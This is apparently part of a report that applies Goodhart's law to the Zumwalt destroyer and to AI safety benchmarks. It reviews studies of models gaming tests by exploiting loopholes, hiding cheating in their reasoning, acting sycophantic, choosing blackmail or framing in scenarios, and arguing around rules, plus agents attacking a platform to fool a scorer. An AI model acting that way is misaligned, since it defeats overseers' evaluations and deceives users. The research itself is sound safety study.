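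It is hard to know when to stop optimising a proxy. Neth suggests continuing until things start getting worse, then looking for a better proxy, but this requires people to notice the decline. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate this turning point in advance for general-purpose AI. Naval designers have a better chance of finding it, and the feasibility design that the Defense Department skipped might have shown where tightening the radar limit stopped being worthwhile.

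### Telling a Goodhart effect from a trade-off

A designer who chooses *x* = 60 and *y* = 40, knowing both numbers, has accepted less toughness as an ordinary trade-off. In a Goodhart effect, the decision-makers rely on the proxy after it has stopped tracking what they want. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether they would have chosen differently if they had known the value of the unmeasured property.

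By this standard, the risk to the hull's stability was a trade-off, since the Navy's researchers knew about it and tested for it. The changes to the deckhouse's fragment protection were probably a trade-off too.

The distinction is less clear when different people know different things. In the builder's case, the worker knows that care is being sacrificed for punctuality, but the owner does not. A shipyard or a programme office could similarly make a trade-off knowingly while the officials who approved the requirements did not know about it. Friedman's doubt about whether those officials realised how large a ship they were ordering suggests that this could have happened, but does not show that it happened with damage resistance.

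### Which mechanism fits the Zumwalt

If the radar requirement made the ship less tough, it most plausibly did so by taking up weight and space. The ballast tanks that Friedman described occupy space that other equipment could use, and the weight of a stealthy structure can leave less for armour. But the Navy also accepted a larger ship, and the finished ship has armour. There is no way to tell whether the requirement made the ship more or less tough overall without a record of what the designers removed, or a comparable design with a flared hull.

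The deckhouse's radar tests went ahead while its fire and shock tests were delayed. The multitask model would predict this order if the programme rewarded radar results more, but the practical problems behind the delay could also have produced it without any pressure to favour radar.

Adversarial gaming is much less plausible. The contractors would have had to lower the measured RCS without lowering the real one, or hide a weakness from the Navy, and nothing in the public record suggests that they did. A proxy can fail without bad intentions, as *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) also concludes from the research on AI. An enemy is a different kind of adversary. If it buys long-wave radar, RCS becomes a worse guide to detection, but the hull is no weaker.

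The Navy's control over its own tests deserves more suspicion. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes moving effort toward what an evaluation covers from making the evaluation itself less effective. Its claims about the second are conjectures about capable AI systems, which might produce work that is hard to assess. The Navy could limit an evaluation more simply, because it decided whether to pay for the shock trial and whether to update the damage models. The effect on DOT&E's knowledge was similar, but the Navy said it left the models out of date for lack of money and time, and there is no evidence that it wanted to conceal a weakness.

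Budget cuts are therefore a serious rival explanation. Neth points out that the cause is hard to identify because value can fall for reasons unrelated to a proxy. Comparing targeted with untargeted measures, as Goodhart does, may help. If the pursuit of stealth had taken resources from everything else, stealth itself should have been protected. Instead the programme gave up one of two planned radars, the ammunition for its guns and, by Bryan Clark's account, part of its stealth margin. Losses this widespread look more like the result of a money shortage than of pursuing one metric at the expense of the others.

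The timing also helps to distinguish the two explanations. The Navy cut the class to three ships in 2008, after it had settled the hull's shape, so the cut could not have caused a weakness in the basic design. The cut could easily have made a shock trial seem less worthwhile, though, whatever the hull's shape.

Stealth may still have contributed to the shortage of money. If it made the ship larger, as Friedman argued, it probably also raised the price, and the price was one reason the Navy bought only three ships. The radar requirement would then have indirectly made the trial less attractive. But the ship's payload and the Navy's change of missions also mattered, so the requirement was at most one of several causes.

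A rigid requirement can also make a budget cut more harmful. If the designer in the earlier example has only 80 units but still has to reach *x* ≥ 60, only 20 are left for toughness and the value falls to about 35. Without the requirement, an even split would give 40. The requirement therefore lowers the value by about 1 unit when the budget is 100 and by more than 5 when it is 80. Asking whether stealth or the budget caused a loss can be misleading, because each can increase the other's damage.

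On present evidence, premise 3 does not explain the missing tests, except perhaps through the ship's cost. Nobody has established that the ship lost any resistance to damage, so there is not yet a known loss to attribute to the radar requirement. A design study that rejected a stronger structure because of its radar echo would change this judgement, as would weight records showing that the programme removed armour to make room for stealth. Even then, it would matter whether the people who approved the choice knew how much protection they were giving up.

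## What AI safety benchmarks measure and what they leave out

Most AI safety benchmarks measure how a model responds to short requests or tasks involving kinds of harm the benchmark designers already knew about. These scores are informative because refusing a dangerous request is part of being safe, but they are weak evidence of how a model behaves when it works on its own for a long time. Some scores also rise simply because models become more capable. The fourth premise, that benchmarks resemble the Zumwalt's radar requirement, depends on what these scores measure.

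### From a prompt to a score

A safety benchmark needs tasks, a scoring rule, a grader to apply the rule, and a way to combine the results. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026), a recent example, has 335 risk categories taken mainly from government regulations and company policies.

One category is deterring people from taking part in democratic processes. A request in this category might be for a leaflet that gives voters the wrong polling date (an invented example). A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, wrote candidate requests for each category in the style of various fictional people, and revised them after a larger model criticised the drafts. A second version of each request begins with an appeal to authority, such as a claim that an election official has approved the leaflet. Another model translated both versions into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. Two versions in four languages make eight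 prompts per category and 2,680 in total.

The model under test receives the request and answers it. GPT-5.4-mini then grades the answer, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive response and 0 for full compliance. A model that writes the leaflet gets 0. The overall score is the mean of all the grades *sᵢ*:

*S* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₂₆₈₀) / 2,680

In the democratic participation category, Mistral Large scored 0.00 (0.17 overall), Llama 3 8B scored 0.22 (0.53 overall) and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.00 (0.89 overall).

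The mean weights every category equally. A model that helped with every request in one category and refused all the others would score 0.997, whether that category was cheating at school or developing a weapon.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 overall, but only because filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Their scores therefore measure only the filters. The evaluation did not measure how often the filters block harmless requests, so a filter that blocked everything would also score 1.00.

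The choice of prompts can change which model looks safer. On the English prompts from the benchmark's 2024 version, Kimi K2 scored 0.81 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.61. On the new English prompts, with the same grader, Kimi K2 fell to 0.62 and Llama 3.3 70B rose to 0.64.

The grader can introduce errors too. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes evidence that models used as graders can favour longer answers, certain formatting and text that resembles their own. AILuminate, described in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, uses several specialised models as graders and rates each system on a five-point scale relative to other available systems. MLCommons cautions that the prompts are artificial, and that prompt selection and automatic grading cause considerable variance in the results.

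### Four common measures

The simplest measure is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), researchers generally treat safety as refusal, though some now also consider whether the model explains its refusal helpfully. The goal is a model that does not help people do harm. A refusal rate doesn't measure how much harm an answer would enable, how often people make harmful requests in practice, or how many harmless requests the model also refuses.

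Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose correcting for how common each kind of request is:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Yu and colleagues applied this formula to Claude 3 Haiku, taking prevalence from a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8 percent of requests about self-harm, which made up 0.05 percent of real queries, so it would answer such a request about once in 90,000 queries. It refused 84.8 percent of requests for sexual content, which made up 5.93 percent of queries, so it would answer one about once in 110 queries. (Yu and colleagues report a lower exposure for sexual content, but their formula and inputs give this figure.) The refusal rates differ by 13 percentage points, but the exposures differ by a factor of about 800.

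The attack success rate is the share of jailbreaks, or deliberate attempts to get round a model's safeguards, that succeed. It is a proxy for resistance to a determined opponent, but it covers only the attacks that the testers tried and depends heavily on how many tries they allowed. If each attempt had an independent 2 percent chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Good results in normal use are also weak evidence of this resistance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on AILuminate in normal use, but every model tested did worse under jailbreak attempts.

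Truthfulness benchmarks are meant to show whether people can rely on what a model tells them. The best known, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. A correct answer shows that the model has the right information and gave it on that occasion. It doesn't show whether the model would give a false answer despite having the right information, for instance to please a user. That would be a failure of honesty, and honesty can get worse while factual accuracy improves.

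Other benchmarks test agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email or a command line. Their goal property is safe conduct, but each covers only part of it. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks with several steps. The agent's safety score is one minus the average share of each task's grading criteria that it meets, so an agent that tries and fails can score as well as one that refuses. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what other agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe.

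*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) reports results from these three benchmarks for the same 18 models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89. It also had one of the worst scores for resisting hidden instructions, 0.32, and in R-Judge it recognised only 4 percent of the harmless records as harmless. A developer choosing the safest model would pick a different model with each benchmark.

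R-Judge's main score also has a flaw that has nothing to do with AI. The score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right π of the time, which gives

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe without reading it gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models that gave valid answers scored lower, although all five distinguished safe from unsafe records to some extent.

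### Construct validity and two audits

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe traits such as extraversion directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard checks. Tests of the same property should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of different properties (discriminant validity).

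Wang and colleagues compared the AgentHarm benchmark with a separate jailbreak test and found a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. Since both tests score compliance with harmful requests, the correlation supports using AgentHarm as a measure of that behaviour but not of safety in general. The estimate is rough, with a 95 percent interval from 0.17 to 0.97.

Agreement across different kinds of safety is much weaker. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on four benchmarks covering harmful tasks, hidden instructions and the pursuit of goals in unacceptable ways. Agreement between the four rankings, measured by Kendall's *W*, was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Chance could easily produce that much agreement. This result undermines the use of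 one score as a summary of safety, though it doesn't make any of the benchmarks invalid, because a model can resist one danger and not another.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) is the largest audit of construct validity in language-model benchmarks. The team filtered 46,114 articles from six leading conferences by keyword and with a language model. Then 29 experts made the final selection and reviewed 445 articles, each introducing a new or substantially changed benchmark. They recorded how each article defined the property being measured, chose the tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

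About 78 percent of the articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, including definitions of "harmlessness." Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4 percent of the articles gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The missing statistics matter even for a simple benchmark. Suppose one model refuses 90 percent of 500 harmful requests and another refuses 92 percent. If the requests are a random sample, each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

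Only about 8 percent of the benchmarks in this audit tested alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend, so the percentages mostly describe other kinds of benchmarks. The coding also involved a good deal of judgement. Agreement between two reviewers of the same article averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classified each by the risks it covers, how it turns results into a measure of risk, and its connection to real-world harm.

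| Finding | Benchmarks (of 210) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test only known risks with predetermined prompts or triggers | 170 | 81% |
| Score mainly by the share of passes and failures | 166 | 79% |
| Use isolated exchanges of one prompt and one response | 143 | 68% |
| Base definitions or measures on an established framework or standard | 79 | 38% |
| State which risks they do not cover | 72 | 34% |
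| Distinguish between levels of harm | 36 | 17% |

Yu and colleagues call the typical safety score a "proxy-of-a-proxy". A designer reduces an abstract idea such as harmlessness to a set of prompts, then reduces the responses to a number. An error at either step disconnects the score from actual harm. Halving a toxicity score, for instance, doesn't necessarily halve the harm users experience. The counts come from manual coding, and Yu and colleagues advise treating them as indications of a trend. But a moderate number of coding mistakes would not change the finding that most benchmarks test known risks in single exchanges.

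### Safety scores and general capability

A safety score might also measure how capable a model is. In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this with 26 chat models. They put the models' results on 12 tests of general ability into a matrix *B*, with one row per model and one column per test, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. Principal component analysis then found the weighting of the tests, PC₁, along which the models differed most. The capability score of model *i* is

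capabilityᵢ = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results. Ren and colleagues then adjusted the safety scores so that higher always meant safer, ranked the models by capability and by each safety score, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and −1 means they are in reverse order.

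| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | The model recognises moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers people are likely to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attacks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
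| WMDP (biology) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench were at least as closely related to capability as a typical capability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks had this problem. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress. For example, a company could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and advertise this as a safety improvement.

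An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are better informed. But the score then can't show whether the developer did anything for safety beyond making the model more capable. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues point out, since a score full of random errors would also have a low correlation. Their models ranged from very small to fairly large, and correlations tend to be higher across such a wide range than among close competitors.

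Later studies have found that the relationship between safety scores and capability depends on the models, the scoring rule and the kind of safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between agents' safety, measured by how often they chose unsafe actions, and users' ratings of the underlying models. Wang and colleagues' results for R-Judge show the effect of scoring the same answers differently. A score based on both safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a standard knowledge test, while a score based only on how well models recognised safe records had a correlation of 0.16.

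Small samples have also misled researchers. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between one of the R-Judge scores and AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Among 21 models, they also found that more knowledgeable models were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety. With 40 models, that correlation weakened to −0.16.

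*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) found that higher accuracy on a knowledge test went with fewer successful attacks across ten models and ten languages, a correlation of −0.47. When the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03, so the original correlation mostly reflected broad differences between models and between languages. A model that did unusually well on the knowledge test in one language was not noticeably harder to attack in that language.

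### Refusal as a component of safety

If a model refused dangerous requests more often and nothing else about it changed, people would get less help in doing harm. Refusing such requests is therefore a component of safety, much as a low radar cross-section contributes to a ship's survival. The refusal rate on a benchmark is a proxy for this component, because real requests differ from the benchmark's prompts.

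Even a perfect refusal rate offers little protection against harm that doesn't begin with a harmful request. In Wang and colleagues' fictional scenarios, Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85 percent of decisions and o3-mini in 1 percent. The scenarios may not predict what either model would do in a real company, but they test a kind of behaviour that asking a model for help with crimes does not.

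A model that refuses in conversation may also behave differently as an agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) distinguishes between a model's capabilities, what it can do, and its propensities, what it tends to do. Many tests infer propensities from a model's answers to short descriptions of situations. An agent instead receives a mass of emails, files and messages in which nobody has pointed out the moral problem. It can combine many small actions, each harmless by itself, and its earlier actions affect what it faces later. The software around it can also give it memory and prompt it to plan.

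Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary, but several results support them. They cite studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out as agents, without any jailbreak. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o with tools completed about half of AgentHarm's harmful tasks. They also describe a problem specific to long tasks, which a test with one prompt and one response can't reveal. When an agent's working record fills up, its software may summarise the contents and drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting".

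A refusal rate can still be evidence of how a model behaves in long tasks if the same training shapes both. But evaluators have to measure that connection, and the disagreement between agent benchmarks is a reason not to assume it.

### Why benchmarks are still useful

Benchmarks let people compare models under the same conditions. Ulurmak and Kurban contrast them with red teaming, in which testers search freely for failures. Red teaming is better at finding new problems, but because the tests keep changing, it can't show whether one model fails more often than another. A fixed benchmark can, at least for the behaviour it covers. For example, the gap between scores of 0.17 and 0.89 on AIR-BENCH Live is far too large to be the result of a few unlucky prompts.

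Safety benchmarks are also better at detecting danger than at certifying safety. If a model gets a low score because it complied with most of the harmful requests in a benchmark, that shows it will comply with harmful requests, even if the ones tested were artificial. A high score doesn't show how the model would respond to requests outside the benchmark.

Safety benchmarks can also give early warning. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found using the WMDP benchmark that models' knowledge useful for weapons was increasing along with their general capability. They also found that more capable models were more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Developers could act on either trend before it caused serious harm.

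Published scores help outsiders hold AI companies accountable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on areas including risk assessment, current harms and governance. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using benchmark results, company documents and survey responses. The experts did not audit the systems, so without public benchmarks they would have had to rely even more on what the companies chose to disclose.

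Regulators and customers often want one clear number. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, finds this understandable but argues that a single score hides trade-offs, since a model can improve in one respect and get worse in another. Reporting the parts separately keeps much of the benefit of comparison without hiding those trade-offs.

### Properties with no accepted measure

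Researchers have built tests for many kinds of risk, but there is often no agreement on which test to trust. Ulurmak and Kurban found no single protocol that covers several aspects of safety and is applied consistently by developers to leading models. Companies use different attacks, numbers of attempts, graders and reporting rules, so their results are hard to compare.

Some safety properties have hardly any benchmarks. Ren and colleagues excluded transparency, anomaly detection and hidden triggers planted in models from their 2024 study because these areas had no well-established benchmarks. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 benchmarks for agents and concluded that robustness (broadly, whether safe behaviour holds up when conditions change) was still effectively unmeasured. They also found that the field concentrates more on external dangers, such as malicious users, than on dangers that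 arise within the agent, such as pursuing the wrong goal or concealing it from its overseers.

Tests of honesty have a similar problem. Ren and colleagues argued that tests of misconceptions fail to separate honesty from accuracy, because a model may answer wrongly out of ignorance and needs only knowledge to answer correctly. A test of honesty must establish what information the model has before it can show that the model misrepresented it.

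Unforeseen behaviour is even harder to test for, because nobody can write a prompt for a failure they haven't imagined. Yu and colleagues found that only two of 210 benchmarks tested for entirely unanticipated risks. Some of these failures will appear only after release, when millions of people use a system in ways its developers did not expect. A March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cited in Issues in Science and Technology, found that monitoring after release still lacks validated methods and even a common vocabulary.

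## Cases where an AI score rose and another property changed

Researchers have repeatedly raised an AI system's score while something the score left out got worse or failed to improve. Most of these cases are experiments on small models, but one is a product that OpenAI released and withdrew within days. A score can also remain a useful measure despite heavy efforts to raise it. For example, the best result on a very hard mathematics benchmark rose from about 5 percent to 98 percent while AI systems were also solving open problems. The evidence supports the fourth premise for some kinds of score and some ways of raising them, but not for benchmarks in general.

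### Optimising against a stand-in for human judgement

Many chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second model that developers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that score highly. The reward model is a proxy for people's preferences, and it is expensive to collect enough human judgements to see exactly where the proxy fails.

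Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained much smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels, and optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

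They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score wins. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the answers the optimised system gives, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the gold score *R* followed these curves:

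*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning

A larger α makes the score rise faster at first, and a larger β lowers it more as optimisation continues. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at *d* = α/β. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape.

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance *d* | Gold score |
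| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, the gold score peaks when the answer is chosen from about 150, and choosing from 60,000 loses a third of the gain. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

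If the proxy's errors had been independent and normally distributed, they would only have slowed the gold score's rise. Because the score fell, Gao and colleagues attributed the result mostly to the extremal Goodhart effect. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the problem. Optimising a language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) instead of 1.2 billion did not make the problem worse, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The experiment used no human raters, so it also can't measure the gap between what raters choose and what people want.

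Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the best-of-*n* design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to study how much extra preference data helps. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score achievable with each.

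That peak grew roughly as √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation, a plain logarithm 99.0 percent, and a straight line in *M* 57.1 percent. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log *M*), collecting 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40 percent. The theory behind the formula also suggests stopping early enough that the KL divergence grows no faster than log *M*. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested this with human preferences.

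Optimising a flawed proxy does not always make the goal rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so optimising it does no harm. Errors matter when they favour the answers that optimisation selects. The paper also cites a case in which a change to a model's prompt raised a score for its explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by mimicking wording, while the model's precision at finding defects stayed flat.

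### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users when it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

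Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions in ordinary use, and the small number of users given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI went with the test results and launched it. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

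OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's written guidance for its models discouraged it, but no test in the release process tracked it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users trying to do direct harm. OpenAI was researching related subjects, such as emotional reliance, but had not turned that research into release tests. It also had not explicitly told testers to look for flattery, and some of them were more concerned about changes in the model's tone and style.

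The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it depended partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal. A model that had learned to please users would therefore do well in both training and the test. The offline evaluations didn't share that bias, but they were too narrow to catch the problem.

This is the best example of the pattern in a released product, and OpenAI itself admitted it. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because outsiders can't tell how much of the effect came from the user ratings. OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish any scores or measure of how much more sycophantic the model became.

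### Learning to cheat on coding tasks

A model can also raise its score by reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the task as intended. Training a model to do this may change how it behaves in unrelated situations. In Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, models that learned to cheat on the company's own coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tests.

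Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute could not examine Anthropic's models or training methods, so they tried to reproduce the result with open ones. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes their experiments on four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Each model wrote programs, and automatic tests checked them. The researchers left three loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or rewrite the test report so that it read "passed".

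Some models received instructions that described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them. Others learned of the loopholes from about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts. For comparison, Golechha and colleagues trained models in the same way but with the loopholes closed.

All four models learned to cheat in most runs when their instructions described the loopholes. With the documents alone, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models did not. The effect on other behaviour was much less consistent. The average rate of misaligned behaviour across the tests was 4.0 to 6.4 percent in the most misaligned runs with instructions, 5.7 to 12.8 percent in runs with documents, and 2.3 to 14.8 percent in runs with both.

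The higher averages came mostly from one test, which measured whether a model would frame a colleague. The worst model did so 71 percent of the time. Because the average covers six tests, that result contributes about 12 of the model's 14.8 points. The model's rates on the other tests in the published breakdown ranged from 3.0 to 10.5 percent.

The comparison models make the result even less clear. One Olmo model that cheated was among the most misaligned, but its counterpart with the loopholes closed had also drifted slightly toward misalignment. The largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned in the combined setting. In two models, training on the documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning. The results from Golechha and colleagues therefore support the claim that learning to cheat can lead to worse behaviour elsewhere, but not that it reliably does.

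They also found a side effect, which Anthropic had not described, of a penalty that developers often add to keep a model close to its original behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked much like stopping training early. Here, models trained with it still cheated, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. That would have made the reasoning more likely to mislead anyone reading it to catch cheating.

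Cheating has also had effects outside experiments. During an evaluation, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They focused mainly on getting the scorer to accept their cheating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry into the agents by METR and Redwood Research.

### Good behaviour that depends on the setting

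A developer who discovers misbehaviour can train the model on examples of good behaviour until it passes the tests again, but the misbehaviour may remain in other settings. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that a study by Anthropic found this after further training on human feedback, and then examines the problem in simpler experiments.

Dubiński and colleagues started from an earlier finding that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. Mixing harmless chat examples into the training data seems to prevent this. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on such mixtures, then asked open questions like "How do I make a quick buck?" both normally and with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

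| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, normal question | Misaligned answers, Python format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The formatting instruction is harmless, but it resembles the insecure training examples. Other cues also triggered misaligned answers. After training on recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Its score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, did not fall.

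Training on good examples afterwards, instead of mixing them in, had a similar result. Even after 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, models that had learned from insecure code could look aligned on the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt contained hints of code. These remedies did also reduce misbehaviour when the cues were present. Dubiński and colleagues describe their setup as small and artificial, and real developers do not deliberately train models on insecure code. But some bad examples can slip into any large training set, and the standard questions would not have revealed their effect.

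*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) more directly compared a model's behavior in conversation with its behavior as an agent. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, to follow a short constitution with rules such as avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. The training used documents about the rules, example answers, and reinforcement learning with another model as judge.

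The trained models cheated less than the original on single-prompt tasks that reveal an exploitable grading method, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful". They cheated about as often as the original on agentic coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions and so can be passed only by cheating. In a separate test of agents, two of the three trained models took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original. A developer who looked only at the single-prompt tasks would have concluded that the models had learned to follow the rule against gaming evaluations.

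Khursheed and colleagues then deliberately rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalised them for answering the same kind of request in plain words. In the original model, the rate of seriously harmful answers to rewritten requests rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 training steps, while its answers to plain requests barely changed. Because the researchers designed the training to have this effect, the result doesn't show how often such a gap arises by accident. It does show that a standard refusal test can miss a gap this large.

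The models with a constitution learned more slowly, reaching 60 percent after 60 steps, but had almost caught up with the original model after 120. Teaching them the rules had done little to stop the harmful answers, but it had taught them to argue around the rules. In 92 percent of their harmful answers, compared with 34 percent of the original model's, the preceding reasoning argued that the rules did not apply, for instance because an improvised blade was only a small weapon.

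Some of the training lasted. After reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the models with a constitution still cheated less than the original model on the single-prompt tasks. After the training on harmful requests, they lied barely more than before. Khursheed and colleagues studied one small model, and larger ones may retain their rules better or worse. Commercial developers have also missed problems in testing. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release auditing did not lead it to expect misalignment as severe as its models later showed in real security incidents.

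### What refusing more can cost

Safety training can also damage other useful properties. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to reason at length before answering. They measured the percentage of harmful questions that each model answered harmfully, and its average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests. Then they trained the model on 1,000 examples of refusals, in one of two styles.

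| Version of the model | Harmful answers | Reasoning accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| After reasoning training, then short refusals | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| After reasoning training, then refusals with long reasoning | 30.8% | 56.3% |

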